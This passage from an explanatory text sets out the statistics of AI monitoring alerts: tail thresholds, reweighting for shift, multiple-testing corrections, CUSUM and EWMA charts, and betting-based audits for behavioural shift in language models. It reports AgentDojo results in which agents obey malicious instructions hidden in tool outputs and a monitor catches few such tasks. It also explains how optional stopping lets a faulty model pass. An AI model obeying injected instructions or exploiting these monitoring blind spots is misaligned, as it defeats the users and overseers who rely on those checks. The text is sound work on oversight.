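Suppose the operator has 1,000 reference scores, and 50 of them exceed a level u by an average of β. In a simple model, the excess over u follows an exponential curve, so the share of normal scores above u + x is 5% × e^(−x/β). This share is 0.1% when x = β × ln 50, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of u + 3.9β. For a rate of 0.01%, the threshold is u + 6.2β.

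These thresholds depend on the assumed shape of the tail. Statisticians often use a broader family of curves, the *generalised Pareto distribution*, whose shape parameter sets how heavy the tail is. The exponential curve has a shape of 0. If the true shape is 0.3 and the average excess is still β, the threshold meant to give a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives 0.19%, and the one meant to give 0.01% gives 0.066%, nearly seven times the intended rate. Fitting the shape as well as β would help, but 50 scores give only a rough estimate of it. The error grows as the operator extrapolates further, and the reference sample has too few scores that far into the tail to reveal it.

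*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) uses a *kernel density estimate*, which replaces each reference score with a small smooth curve and adds the curves together. The p-value is the area under the combined curve beyond the new score, so it can fall below 1/(m + 1). The paper reports that this method restored detections in cases where ranked p-values had produced none, and that error rates stayed within their limits in its tests. However, the method is only approximately valid, and the approximation improves as the reference sample grows. Beyond the highest reference score, the p-value depends heavily on the width and shape of the individual curves, which the analyst chooses or estimates.

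### When deployment differs from the reference sample

All these thresholds rely on normal units in service resembling the reference sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reference runs are coding and 100 are research, and the operator sets the threshold by ranking raw scores so that the false-alarm rate is 1%. If only research runs score high enough to raise alerts, about 10% of research runs will raise one. When research grows to half of all runs, the overall false-alarm rate rises to about 5%, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. A larger reference sample with the old mix would make the threshold estimate more precise but would not correct the false-alarm rate.

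Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this kind of shift by weighting each reference unit by how much more common its type is in service than in the reference sample. Here the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a research run and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a coding run. The weighted p-value is

p = (total weight of reference scores at least as high + weight of the new unit) / (total weight of all reference scores + weight of the new unit)

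The reference weights add up to 1,000. If exactly one research run in the reference sample scores at least as high as a new research run, p is (5 + 5)/1,005, or just under 1%, which raises an alert. With two such runs, p is 1.5% and there is no alert. The false-alarm rate for research runs therefore falls to about 2%, and the overall rate returns to 1%.

When the difference is more complicated than a change between two groups, the operator can estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish reference inputs from current ones. Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aerofoil noise, using prediction intervals meant to miss 10% of values, where a miss corresponds to a false alarm on a normal unit. After they changed the mix of test cases, unweighted intervals missed 17.8%. Intervals with the true weights missed 9.2%, and those with estimated weights missed 9.0%.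 The data had only five input variables. Chatbot requests vary in far more ways, so their weights would be harder to estimate.

Weighting also reduces the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example, 1,000 reference runs are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones. The lowest possible p-value for a research run rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, so an alert that requires 0.1% could never fire on a research run. Hennhöfer and Preisach call this "resolution collapse". Adding randomness to the p-value removes the lower limit, but the alert can then miss an extreme case because of an unlucky draw.

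Reweighting cannot help with types of request that are missing from the reference sample. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states the condition that any input seen in service could also have occurred in the reference data. If the chatbot launches in Japanese and the reference sample contains no Japanese, reweighting cannot show how normal Japanese responses score.

The method also assumes that normal scores for a given type of request stay the same. An update that makes harmless answers longer might raise their suspicion scores, and reweighting requests would not correct the threshold. As with conditional baselines, the weights should depend on the request, not on the model's response.

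Xie finds exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and the sources a model retrieves can change. Xie writes that operators may need to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them after a monitor detects a lasting change. To guarantee a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, operators must collect at least 299 new independent normal units, and until then the alert has no guaranteed rate.

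## Testing many metrics and many responses at once

A false-alarm rate of 1% applies to one score on one alarm unit, but operators usually check more than one. Before releasing a new model version, a company might compare it with the approved version on 200 *metrics*, which here means scores that summarise the whole model, such as its refusal rate or average toxicity rating. Each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm.

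### How false alarms add up

Suppose an update changes nothing, the 200 metrics are independent, and their z-scores follow the normal curve. With a two-sided threshold of 3, each metric has a 0.27% chance of a false alarm, so the expected number of false alarms is 200 × 0.0027 = 0.54. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0027)²⁰⁰, or 42%. With a threshold of 2, the expected number is 9 and at least one is practically certain.

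Statisticians call a group of tests a *family*, and they call the chance of at least one false alarm in that group the *family-wise error rate*.

Real metrics are often correlated. A change in tone, for example, might affect toxicity, politeness and answer length together. Correlation changes how false alarms cluster but not their expected number, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are related. If all 200 metrics were copies of one another, 99.73% of release checks on unchanged models would have no false alarms and 0.27% would have 200, for an average of 0.54 per check.

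Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, simulated eight unchanged metrics, each tested at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm was 34% when the metrics were independent and 8.9% when their correlation was 0.95. The expected number of false alarms per check of all eight metrics is 0.4 in both cases, so checks that produced any false alarms averaged 1.2 with independent metrics and 4.5 with correlated ones. Four alerts from closely related metrics may therefore come from a single chance fluctuation.

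### From responses to tasks

False alarms also add up when several responses are grouped into one unit for review. Suppose an AI agent produces ten responses during a task, and an alert on any of them sends the whole task to a reviewer. If each normal response has a 5% false-alarm rate and the responses are independent, the false-alarm rate for the whole task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 responses it is about 64%.

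Responses within a task usually resemble each other, so the true rate may be lower. Gao gives bounds that hold for any kind of dependence. If each of n responses has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate per task is at least p and at most np (or 1, if np exceeds 1). For ten responses at 5%, the rate per task can be as low as 5%, if all ten always raise alerts together, or as high as 50%, if no two ever raise alerts in the same task. More data on single responses cannot narrow this range, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole tasks.

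The threshold can come from the highest score in each normal task, as with repeated runs of one task. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for AI agents, using the highest score across all steps of each reference run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts a false alarm whenever any step of a safe output crosses the threshold.

The operator could instead divide the allowed false-alarm rate among the steps. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes both methods for image generators, which build a picture over many steps. Dividing the rate takes much more reference data when the thresholds come from ranked scores. For 50 steps and an average rate of 5% per run, each step gets 0.1%, which requires at least 999 reference runs, compared with 19 for ranking the maxima.

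Both methods raise the threshold, so the alert misses more bad responses. If a task has ten responses with independent, normally distributed scores, a false alarm rate of 5% per task requires a rate of about 0.5% per response, which raises the one-sided threshold from 1.64 to 2.57.

Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, which measures whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. The monitor read the visible text and predicted whether the agent would obey. Gao capped its false-alarm rate at 5% per task, first with one attempt at each task and then with ten, which required a higher threshold. With one attempt, the monitor caught 5 of the 14 tasks in which the agent obeyed. With ten, it caught an unsafe attempt in only 2 of 38 such tasks. These numbers are small, and the two sets of tasks differed, so the higher threshold may not explain the whole drop.

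### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest way to limit the family-wise error rate is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed rate by the number of tests. For 200 metrics and an overall rate of 5%, each metric gets a rate of 5%/200 = 0.025%, which corresponds to a two-sided z-score threshold of 3.66.

The correction works because the chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the expected number of false alarms, which is now 200 × 0.00025 = 0.05. Correlation does not change the expected number, so this limit holds for any dependence between metrics. When metrics are strongly correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary. In Schultzberg's simulation, it reduced the family-wise error rate to 5.1% for independent metrics and 1.2% for highly correlated ones.

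The higher threshold makes real changes harder to detect. If a change gives a metric an average z-score of 4, a threshold of 3 detects it 84% of the time and a threshold of 3.66 detects it 63% of the time.

The operator can divide the 5% unequally, as long as the parts add up to 5%. Ten metrics for dangerous behaviour could share 4%, which gives each a threshold of 2.88. The other 190 would share the remaining 1%, which gives each a threshold of 4.04. The operator has to choose the split before seeing the results.

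### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false alarms but limits their share of the alerts. It uses the *p-value* of each z-score, which for a two-sided test is the probability of a score at least that far from zero when nothing has changed.

The operator ranks the m p-values from lowest to highest and compares the k-th lowest with kα/m, where α is the chosen limit, such as 5%. The operator then finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below kα/m and raises alerts for the k lowest p-values. Here are the five lowest p-values from a check of ten metrics with α = 5%. The other five are all above 0.1.

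| Rank | Metric | z | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusals of harmless requests | 3.29 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | Answer length | 2.65 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Flattery | −2.39 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| 4 | Toxicity | 2.35 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | Factual errors | 2.04 | 0.041 | 0.025 |

The largest rank with a p-value within its limit is 4, so the first four metrics raise alerts. Flattery raises one even though its p-value is above its own limit. The Bonferroni limit is 0.005 for every metric, so only refusals would raise an alert. With no correction, all five metrics would.

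We can explain the limits by counting the false alarms they allow. If every metric had the limit kα/m, the m metrics would produce at most kα false alarms on average, which is a share α of k alerts.

The procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected value of

false alarms / total alerts

where the fraction counts as zero when there are no alerts. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, state the guarantee more precisely. The false discovery rate is at most α times the share of metrics that have not changed, provided the tests are independent or have a particular form of positive dependence. A more cautious version, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, works under any dependence. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.9 for 200 metrics.

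If no metric has really changed, any alert makes the share of false alerts 100%, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The two rates differ once there is a real change. A metric that has clearly changed takes the first rank, so the next metric only has to meet a limit of 2α/m. In Schultzberg's simulations of this case, the chance of at least one false alarm was 8.8% to 9.6% with α at 5%.

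*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares the procedures in 20,000 simulated trials of a reading app. Each trial had 20 outcomes, three of which had really changed. Without any correction, each real change had an 81% chance of being detected.

| Procedure | Real changes found, out of 3 | Chance of any false alarm | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1.27 | 4.2% | 2.2% |
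| Benjamini–Hochberg | 1.54 | 10.9% | 4.2% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1.02 | 2.6% | 1.2% |

Uncorrected tests would find about 2.4 of the three changes, but would also raise 0.85 false alarms per trial.

Even with a false discovery rate of 5%, more than 5% of a year's alerts can be false. Suppose a company checks 100 updates, of which 95 change nothing and five have real faults that the check always detects. If 5% of the harmless updates raise a false alarm, nearly five harmless updates go to review along with the five faulty ones. The false discovery rate is still about 5%, because it is the average share of false alerts per check, and the about 90 checks without alerts count as zero.

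### Choosing a correction

Bonferroni suits alerts that each lead to a disruptive action, such as blocking a release or waking an engineer. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of alerts that a team reviews together, especially after a major update that has probably changed many metrics. In such a list, a few false entries matter less than missing several real changes.

Schultzberg favours Bonferroni for product experiments, where most changes have no effect and each false positive can lead a team to ship a useless feature. Schultzberg works on Spotify's experimentation platform, which supports only Bonferroni. Schultzberg also argues that the correction makes it easy to report the size of each change. If an operator reports all 200 changes with a margin of 3.66 standard errors on either side, there is at least a 95% chance that every range contains the true value. Calculating such ranges with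 Benjamini–Hochberg requires a less familiar method.

Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends using Benjamini–Hochberg to find which of an AI system's many input features have shifted, then estimating how far each of those has moved. The same two steps would work for a list of behavioural metrics. Estimated shifts tend to be too large for metrics that only just raised an alert, because many of them would not have passed the threshold without an overestimate.

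The operator also has to decide which metrics belong in the family, based on how the company uses the results. If an alert on any of 200 metrics can block a release, all 200 belong in the family. The company might instead release a model only if every metric passes a test showing that it is not meaningfully worse than before. Schultzberg points out that this rule needs no correction against wrongly approving a model, since a model that is worse on one metric still has to pass that metric's test. However, adding metrics makes a good model more likely to fail at least one test.

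### Why the corrections need accurate tails

Errors in the assumed curve are usually larger further into the tail, so they usually affect a threshold of 3.66 more than a threshold of 3. If the operator estimates each metric's mean and standard deviation from 30 normally distributed values, the true false-alarm rate at 3.66 is about 0.12%, nearly five times the intended 0.025%. Across 200 independent metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm is then 21% instead of 5%.

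Conformal p-values don't assume a particular curve, but with 1,000 reference values for each metric, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. This is four times the Bonferroni limit of 0.00025, so no metric could trigger an alert, however much it had changed. Alerts would require at least 3,999 reference values per metric. For a metric that summarises the whole model, each reference value takes a complete run of the test, so collecting even 1,000 would need a lot of computation.

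Benjamini–Hochberg can still raise alerts with 1,000 reference values, but only if at least four metrics raise them together (200/(0.05 × 1,001), rounded up, from a bound that Deng and Fu give). If the operator applies the procedure to a day's 10,000 responses with the same number of reference scores, it raises either no alerts or at least 200, so a disastrous response on its own would never raise an alert.

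Deng and Fu prove that, under suitable assumptions about the scores, the operator can lower the p-values by adding independent random draws and still control the false discovery rate. They also show that giving the most favourable draws to the most suspicious scores can break this guarantee. Randomisation sometimes produces more detections, but they conclude that it is not generally a substitute for a larger reference sample.

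When many responses share one reference sample, an unlucky sample distorts all their p-values together. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average. But Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a whole batch is normal, can raise too many false alarms. With three new responses for every reference response, its false-alarm rate in large samples is 20.5% instead of the nominal 5%.

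### Joint tests

Testing each metric separately ignores how metrics normally move together. Suppose that refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. A new version has a z-score of −1.5 for harmful requests and +1.5 for harmless ones. Neither z-score is unusual on its own, but the combination is, because the model now refuses fewer harmful requests but more harmless ones.

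The *Mahalanobis distance*, D, measures how unusual a combination is:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of new values, μ is the list of baseline means, and Σ is the *covariance matrix*, which holds the variance of each metric and the covariance of each pair. For a single metric, D² is simply z². For two metrics with correlation r, it is

D² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

In the example, D² = (2.25 + 3.6 + 2.25) / 0.36 = 22.5. If the metrics are jointly normal, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per metric. For two metrics, the probability that D² is at least 22.5 is e^(−22.5/2), about 1 in 77,000. If both z-scores had been +1.5, D² would be 2.5, which an unchanged model exceeds 29% of the time.

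A single joint test replaces many separate ones, so it needs no correction for multiple testing. It is best at detecting small changes spread over many metrics and is weak when only one metric changes. The table compares it with the Bonferroni correction for 200 independent metrics, with each method set to a 5% chance of any false alarm.

| Change | Bonferroni detects | Joint test detects |
|---|---|---|
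| One metric moves by 5 standard deviations | 91% | About a third |
| All 200 metrics move by 1 standard deviation | 54% | Nearly 100% |

A joint alert also does not identify which metrics moved, so the reviewer still has to look at them individually.

In practice, the operator has to estimate the means and covariances. *Hotelling's T²* is D² calculated with these estimates, and it needs a higher limit to allow for estimation error. For 20 metrics and 50 reference runs, the chi-squared limit for a 5% false-alarm rate is 31.4, but T² exceeds that limit for more than half of unchanged models. The correct limit, from the F distribution, is about 64. With 1,000 reference runs, it falls to about 32.

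The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of metrics. A covariance matrix for 200 metrics contains 20,100 distinct values, and the formula cannot be used with 200 or fewer reference runs. Even with two metrics and 30 runs, an estimated correlation of 0.8 is compatible with true correlations from about 0.62 to 0.90. Over that range, D² for the refusal example varies from 12 to 45. Joint tests are therefore more practical for small groups of related metrics than for all 200 at once.

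### Metrics chosen after seeing the data

All these methods require the operator to know how many tests there were. That number is easy to get wrong when someone chooses a metric or subgroup after looking at the results. Suppose a chatbot's overall refusal rate is normal, but an analyst splits the traffic into 50 groups by language and topic and reports the group with the highest z-score. If the groups are independent and nothing has changed, that z-score will be above 2.2 half the time. A z-score of 2.2 has a one-sided p-value of 1.4%, which looks like good evidence if the report leaves out the other 49 groups.

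False alarms can multiply even if the analyst doesn't calculate every z-score. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that when the data influence the choice of metric, cutoff or subset, the effective number of tests is much larger than the number reported. An analyst who would have reported an unusual result on any of four metrics, at any of three cutoffs, in any of 50 groups had 600 chances to find one.

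Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, shows how large the effect can be when a system looks for combinations. Suppose a system checks people against 1,000 independent attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is about 3 × 10⁻³⁵. But an innocent person matches five attributes on average, and the chance of matching at least any 15 of the 1,000 is 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, this would produce about 226 false alerts. Similarly, a response with 15 unusual features may look impossible to explain by chance if the reviewer forgets that the monitor checked 1,000 features.

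*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends setting the metrics and cutoffs in advance and reporting every comparison. A monitoring team cannot always set them in advance, because it cannot foresee every fault, but it can treat an unexpected result as a lead and test it on new data. If refusals looked high in Portuguese medical questions on Monday, the team can name that group and its threshold before looking at Tuesday's data. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for the 50 groups. If Monday's result was due to chance, Tuesday's z-score will be about zero on average, whereas a lasting fault will raise it again. An error in that group's baseline could also produce a second high score, so the team should check the baseline before blaming the model.

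## Checking the same metric repeatedly over time

A monitor checks the same metric every hour or every day, often for years. Even if the model never changes, the metric will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator needs to know how long that usually takes. The *average run length* is the mean number of checks up to the first alert. It should be high when the model's behaviour is unchanged and low when it has changed.

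### False alarms and delay

If the checks are independent and each raises an alert with probability p, the average number of checks until an alert, called the average run length, is 1/p. For a two-sided threshold of 3, p is 0.27% when nothing has changed, so false alarms come every 370 checks on average. That is about every 15 days for hourly checks and once a year for daily ones. The intervals vary a lot, with about half shorter than 257 checks and one in ten shorter than 40.

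Suppose a faulty update raises the chatbot's refusal rate from 2.0% to 2.5% and it stays there. With a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, this is a shift of one standard deviation. Each day after the update, z has a 2.28% chance of exceeding 3, so the first alert takes 44 days on average. At 10,000 requests a day, the chatbot will have refused about 2,200 extra requests by then.

A lower threshold shortens the delay but raises more false alarms. The table gives average run lengths for two-sided thresholds on normally distributed z-scores.

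| Threshold | No change | Lasting shift of 1 standard deviation | Lasting shift of 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 15,800 | 741 | 6.3 |

Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, describe a standard way to formalise this trade-off. The operator sets γ, the lowest acceptable average run length when behaviour is unchanged, and looks for the rule with the shortest average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment. For large γ, that delay is at least roughly (ln γ)/I, where I is the information each check gives about the change. For a normally distributed z-score whose mean shifts by δ, I is δ²/2.

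Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 makes false alarms 43 times rarer, but it adds almost 700 checks to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. By the formula, the best possible rule would add only about 2 × ln 43 = 7.5 checks. A threshold on single checks adds so many more because it doesn't use the evidence from earlier checks.

### Cumulative sums

The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small deviations:

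C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

C starts at zero, and the rule raises an alert when C exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k makes C tend to fall when nothing is wrong. The maximum stops C from falling below zero, so a long quiet period cannot offset a later fault. Here is the calculation with k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Check | z | z − k | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
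| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.2 |

The eighth check raises an alert, although no z-score reaches 2. For the chatbot, these z-scores correspond to refusal rates between 2.4% and 2.75%. To detect falls as well, the operator runs a second sum that adds −z − k at each check.

The best k is half the shift that the operator most wants to detect. If the mean of a normal z-score moves from 0 to δ, the evidence from one check is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability density of z after the change divided by its density before. The logarithm of this ratio is δ(z − δ/2), so a CUSUM with k = δ/2 adds up the logarithms, apart from a constant factor. Polunchenko and Raghavan credit Moustakides and Ritov with proving that no rule with the same average run length for unchanged behaviour has a shorter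 delay than this CUSUM when the data and the moment of change are least favourable. The proof assumes that the checks are independent and that the operator knows the distributions of z before and after the change.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for two-sided versions of several rules. The last column is for a weighted average, which the next part explains.

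| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Threshold of 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Weighted average, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM detects the rise to 2.5% in about 10 days instead of 44, so the chatbot refuses about 520 extra requests instead of 2,200. It also raises fewer false alarms. The threshold of 3 detects very large shifts slightly faster, so engineers often use both rules together, but the pair can raise a false alarm as often as every 206 checks.

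A CUSUM alert also helps the reviewer estimate when the change began and how large it is. The estimated start is the last check at which C was zero. If N checks have passed since then, the estimated size is k + C/N. In the example, this is 0.5 + 5.2/8 = 1.15 standard deviations, which corresponds to a refusal rate of about 2.6%.

After a repair, the operator may want to know quickly whether it worked. If a shift of one standard deviation remains, starting C at h/2 instead of zero shortens the average delay before an alarm from 10.4 checks to 6.4. The average interval before a false alarm falls only from 465 checks to 430.

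### Weighted averages

The exponentially weighted moving average, which smooths out skewed scores, can also detect small lasting shifts:

W = λz + (1 − λ) × previous W

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. W starts at zero, and each later check multiplies the influence of earlier z-scores by 1 − λ. If the z-scores are independent, the standard deviation of W approaches √(λ/(2 − λ)), and the alert limit is a multiple of this value.

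*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) tabulates multiples that give an average of 500 checks before a false alarm. For λ = 0.1 the multiple is 2.814, so the limit is 2.814 × 0.229 = 0.65. With the eight z-scores from the CUSUM example, W reaches 0.62 at the seventh check and 0.66 at the eighth, so the moving average raises an alert at the eighth check, as the CUSUM does.

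At this setting, a shift of one standard deviation takes 10.3 checks to detect on average, compared with 54.6 for a threshold on single checks with equally rare false alarms. A larger λ shortens the delay for large shifts. A shift of three standard deviations takes 2.9 checks to detect with λ = 0.1 and 1.9 with λ = 0.5.

The results of Lucas and Saccucci also fit the logarithmic formula. With the best λ in each case, reducing false alarms from one every 100 checks to one every 1,000 lengthens the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 7.0 checks to 11.7. The increase is 4.7 checks, and the formula predicts 4.6.

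Lucas and Saccucci note that putting more responses into each check can replace cumulative methods if all the variation comes from sampling, but not if conditions also differ between checks. The chatbot's daily standard deviation is 0.5 points, and sampling alone would produce only 0.14. Even with unlimited responses each day, the standard deviation would be 0.48 points, so strong evidence of a rise to 2.5% has to come from several days.

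### Run rules

*Run rules* raise alerts for suspicious patterns of z-scores that each stay within the limits. Western Electric published the best-known set in 1956. It adds three patterns to the threshold of 3, all of which require the z-scores to be on the same side of the mean:

- two out of three successive z-scores beyond 2
- four out of five beyond 1
- eight in a row on that side, at any distance.

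In the CUSUM example, the four-out-of-five rule raises an alert at the seventh check, one check earlier than the CUSUM. But each rule adds false alarms. With all four rules, an unchanged model triggers a false alarm every 92 checks on average, or about every four days if the checks are hourly.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* therefore recommends cumulative methods for monitoring new data and run rules for examining past data, where the patterns help engineers guess the cause of a problem. An operator who can tolerate a false alarm every 100 checks could instead lower the limits of a weighted average, which would then detect a shift of one standard deviation after seven checks on average.

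### Baseline errors and related checks

These run lengths assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly and that successive z-scores are independent. If either assumption is wrong, the error affects cumulative methods more than single thresholds, because cumulative methods add up a small constant error just as they add up a small constant fault.

An operator who estimates the baseline mean from 30 values will be wrong by at least a quarter of a standard deviation about 17% of the time. With an error of exactly a quarter, the weighted average with λ = 0.1 raises a false alarm every 106 checks on average instead of every 500, according to Lucas and Saccucci's tables. A threshold on single checks raises one every 374 checks with the same error.

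Successive z-scores are often correlated, since a news event or a large customer's project can keep the refusal rate high for several hours. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring hours and halves with each further hour. The sum of many z-scores then has three times the variance it would have if they were independent, so it tends to get much further from zero by chance. The chance that eight given z-scores all lie on the same side of the mean rises from 0.8% to at least 5.9%. A threshold of 3 still flags 0.27% of ordinary hours, but the false alarms come in clusters.

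*Optimization design of the CUSUM and EWMA charts for autocorrelated processes* reports that traditional charts raise frequent false alarms on autocorrelated data, and *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) finds that correlation significantly affects the run lengths of both chart types. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* is more favourable, finding that the EWMA's ability to detect a shift in the mean is quite robust to correlation. However, a rule can still detect real shifts while raising far too many false alarms.

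One remedy is to raise the limits until false alarms on past data are rare enough. Another is to predict each z-score from the previous one and monitor the prediction errors. If the correlation between successive z-scores is 0.5, the error is z minus half the previous z. Polunchenko and Raghavan note that if the operator knows the correlation and it stays constant, the errors are independent and the ordinary theory applies to them. But a lasting change is harder to detect this way, because after the first check, a shift of one standard deviation in z shifts the errors by only 0.58 of their standard deviation.

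Xie argues that dependence is normal for deployed language models and that the unit of analysis should be a whole sequence of interactions. Xie records each interaction as a prompt with its context, a response, and any feedback from the user or a tool, each of which can depend on everything that came before. For example, if a chatbot wrongly refuses a request, the user may rephrase it and get a second refusal, which is not independent evidence of a fault. Xie therefore suggests looking for a change in the distribution of the score given its history.

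Xie's article is a discussion piece without experiments, so it doesn't show how well such a monitor would work. A simple first step is to treat each conversation as one alarm unit, which removes the dependence within conversations but not between them.

### Repeating an ordinary test until it fires

An operator might keep adding to one sample instead of testing each day's data separately. Suppose the operator compares a new version with the approved one on 500 responses, using a two-sided threshold of 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. If there is no alert, the operator adds 500 more responses, tests all 1,000, and so on. Statisticians call this *optional stopping*, because the operator decides when to stop based on the results. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm if the batches are independent and of equal size.

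| Tests on the growing sample | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

The chance of a false alarm is lower than for separate samples, where 20 tests would give 64%, because the tests share most of their data. But it still approaches 100% as testing continues, because the z-score of the growing sample keeps fluctuating and eventually crosses any fixed threshold, even if the model has not changed.

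Optional stopping can also hide a fault. If a faulty version fails a test 90% of the time, a team that reruns the test on fresh data has a 65% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts.

An operator who plans exactly 20 tests can divide the 5% among them, as with 20 separate metrics, but permanent monitoring has no planned number of tests to divide it by.

### Tests by betting

A *test by betting* allows any number of checks. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed. Before each check, the bettor chooses a payoff, which is a function of the new data. The payoff can never be negative, and its average has to be at most 1 if nothing has changed. The bettor's wealth after t checks is the product of the payoffs so far:

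wealth = payoff₁ × payoff₂ × … × payoffₜ

If nothing has changed, no strategy can raise the average wealth above 1. *Ville's inequality* states that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is therefore at most α. For example, if a bettor who stops at 20 had more than a 5% chance of reaching it, their average final wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, which is impossible. An operator who raises an alert when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check the results.

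For normal z-scores, one valid payoff is e^(z − 0.5), the likelihood ratio for a shift of one standard deviation. With the z-scores from the CUSUM example, the wealth after each of the first five checks is 2.0, 2.7, 7.4, 11.0 and 24.5, so the fifth check raises an alert.

### Auditing a model for a shift in behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024, presented at ICLR 2025) applies betting to language models. The test is intended partly for regulators that have certified a model and later want to know whether the company still serves the same one. The auditor only needs to send prompts to both versions and read the answers.

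At each step, both models answer the same prompt, and a *behaviour score* rates each answer from 0 to 1. Richter and colleagues mostly used toxicity ratings from Perspective API, an automated grader. If b is the approved model's score and b′ is the current model's, then

payoff = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The *betting function* φ is a neural network that turns a score into a number between −½ and ½, which keeps the payoff positive. After each batch, the researchers train φ on all the data so far to make the wealth grow as fast as possible, then use it for the next batch. The payoff remains a fair bet because φ is trained only on data from earlier batches.

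Suppose the current model has been more toxic so far, and training has set φ(s) = −0.4s. If the approved model's answer scores 0.05 and the current model's scores 0.45, the payoff with ε = 0 is 1 − 0.02 + 0.18 = 1.16. Wealth would reach 20 after 21 such prompts in a row. If both models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the average payoff is 1.

The *tolerance* ε lets the auditor ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) over all permitted φ. If this distance is at most ε, the average payoff is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1.

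The researchers ran the test without a tolerance on three open models: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained each model further to remove its safety training, saving ten versions, or *checkpoints*, along the way. They then compared each checkpoint with its original in 48 runs of 2,000 prompts, with α set at 5%. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes.

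To measure false alarms, Richter and colleagues compared each original model with itself in 24 runs of 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models. This is weak evidence on its own, because even zero false alarms in 24 runs would be compatible with a true rate of 11%. The proof supports the guarantee more strongly.

The tolerance experiment tested whether training Llama 3 on unrelated tasks had made it more toxic. The smallest tolerance, 0.0038, was the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. At low tolerances, the test detected all five retrained versions in every run. The version furthest from the original was trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a reference model deliberately trained to refuse less.

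Detection fell as the tolerance approached each version's true distance from the original. For one version, 3 of 24 runs raised a false alarm at two of the tolerance settings. The paper puts the probability of this result at 8.6%, which is the chance of exactly three false alarms at a 5% rate. The chance of three or more is 11.6%, so the result does not contradict the guarantee. The true distance was also only an estimate.

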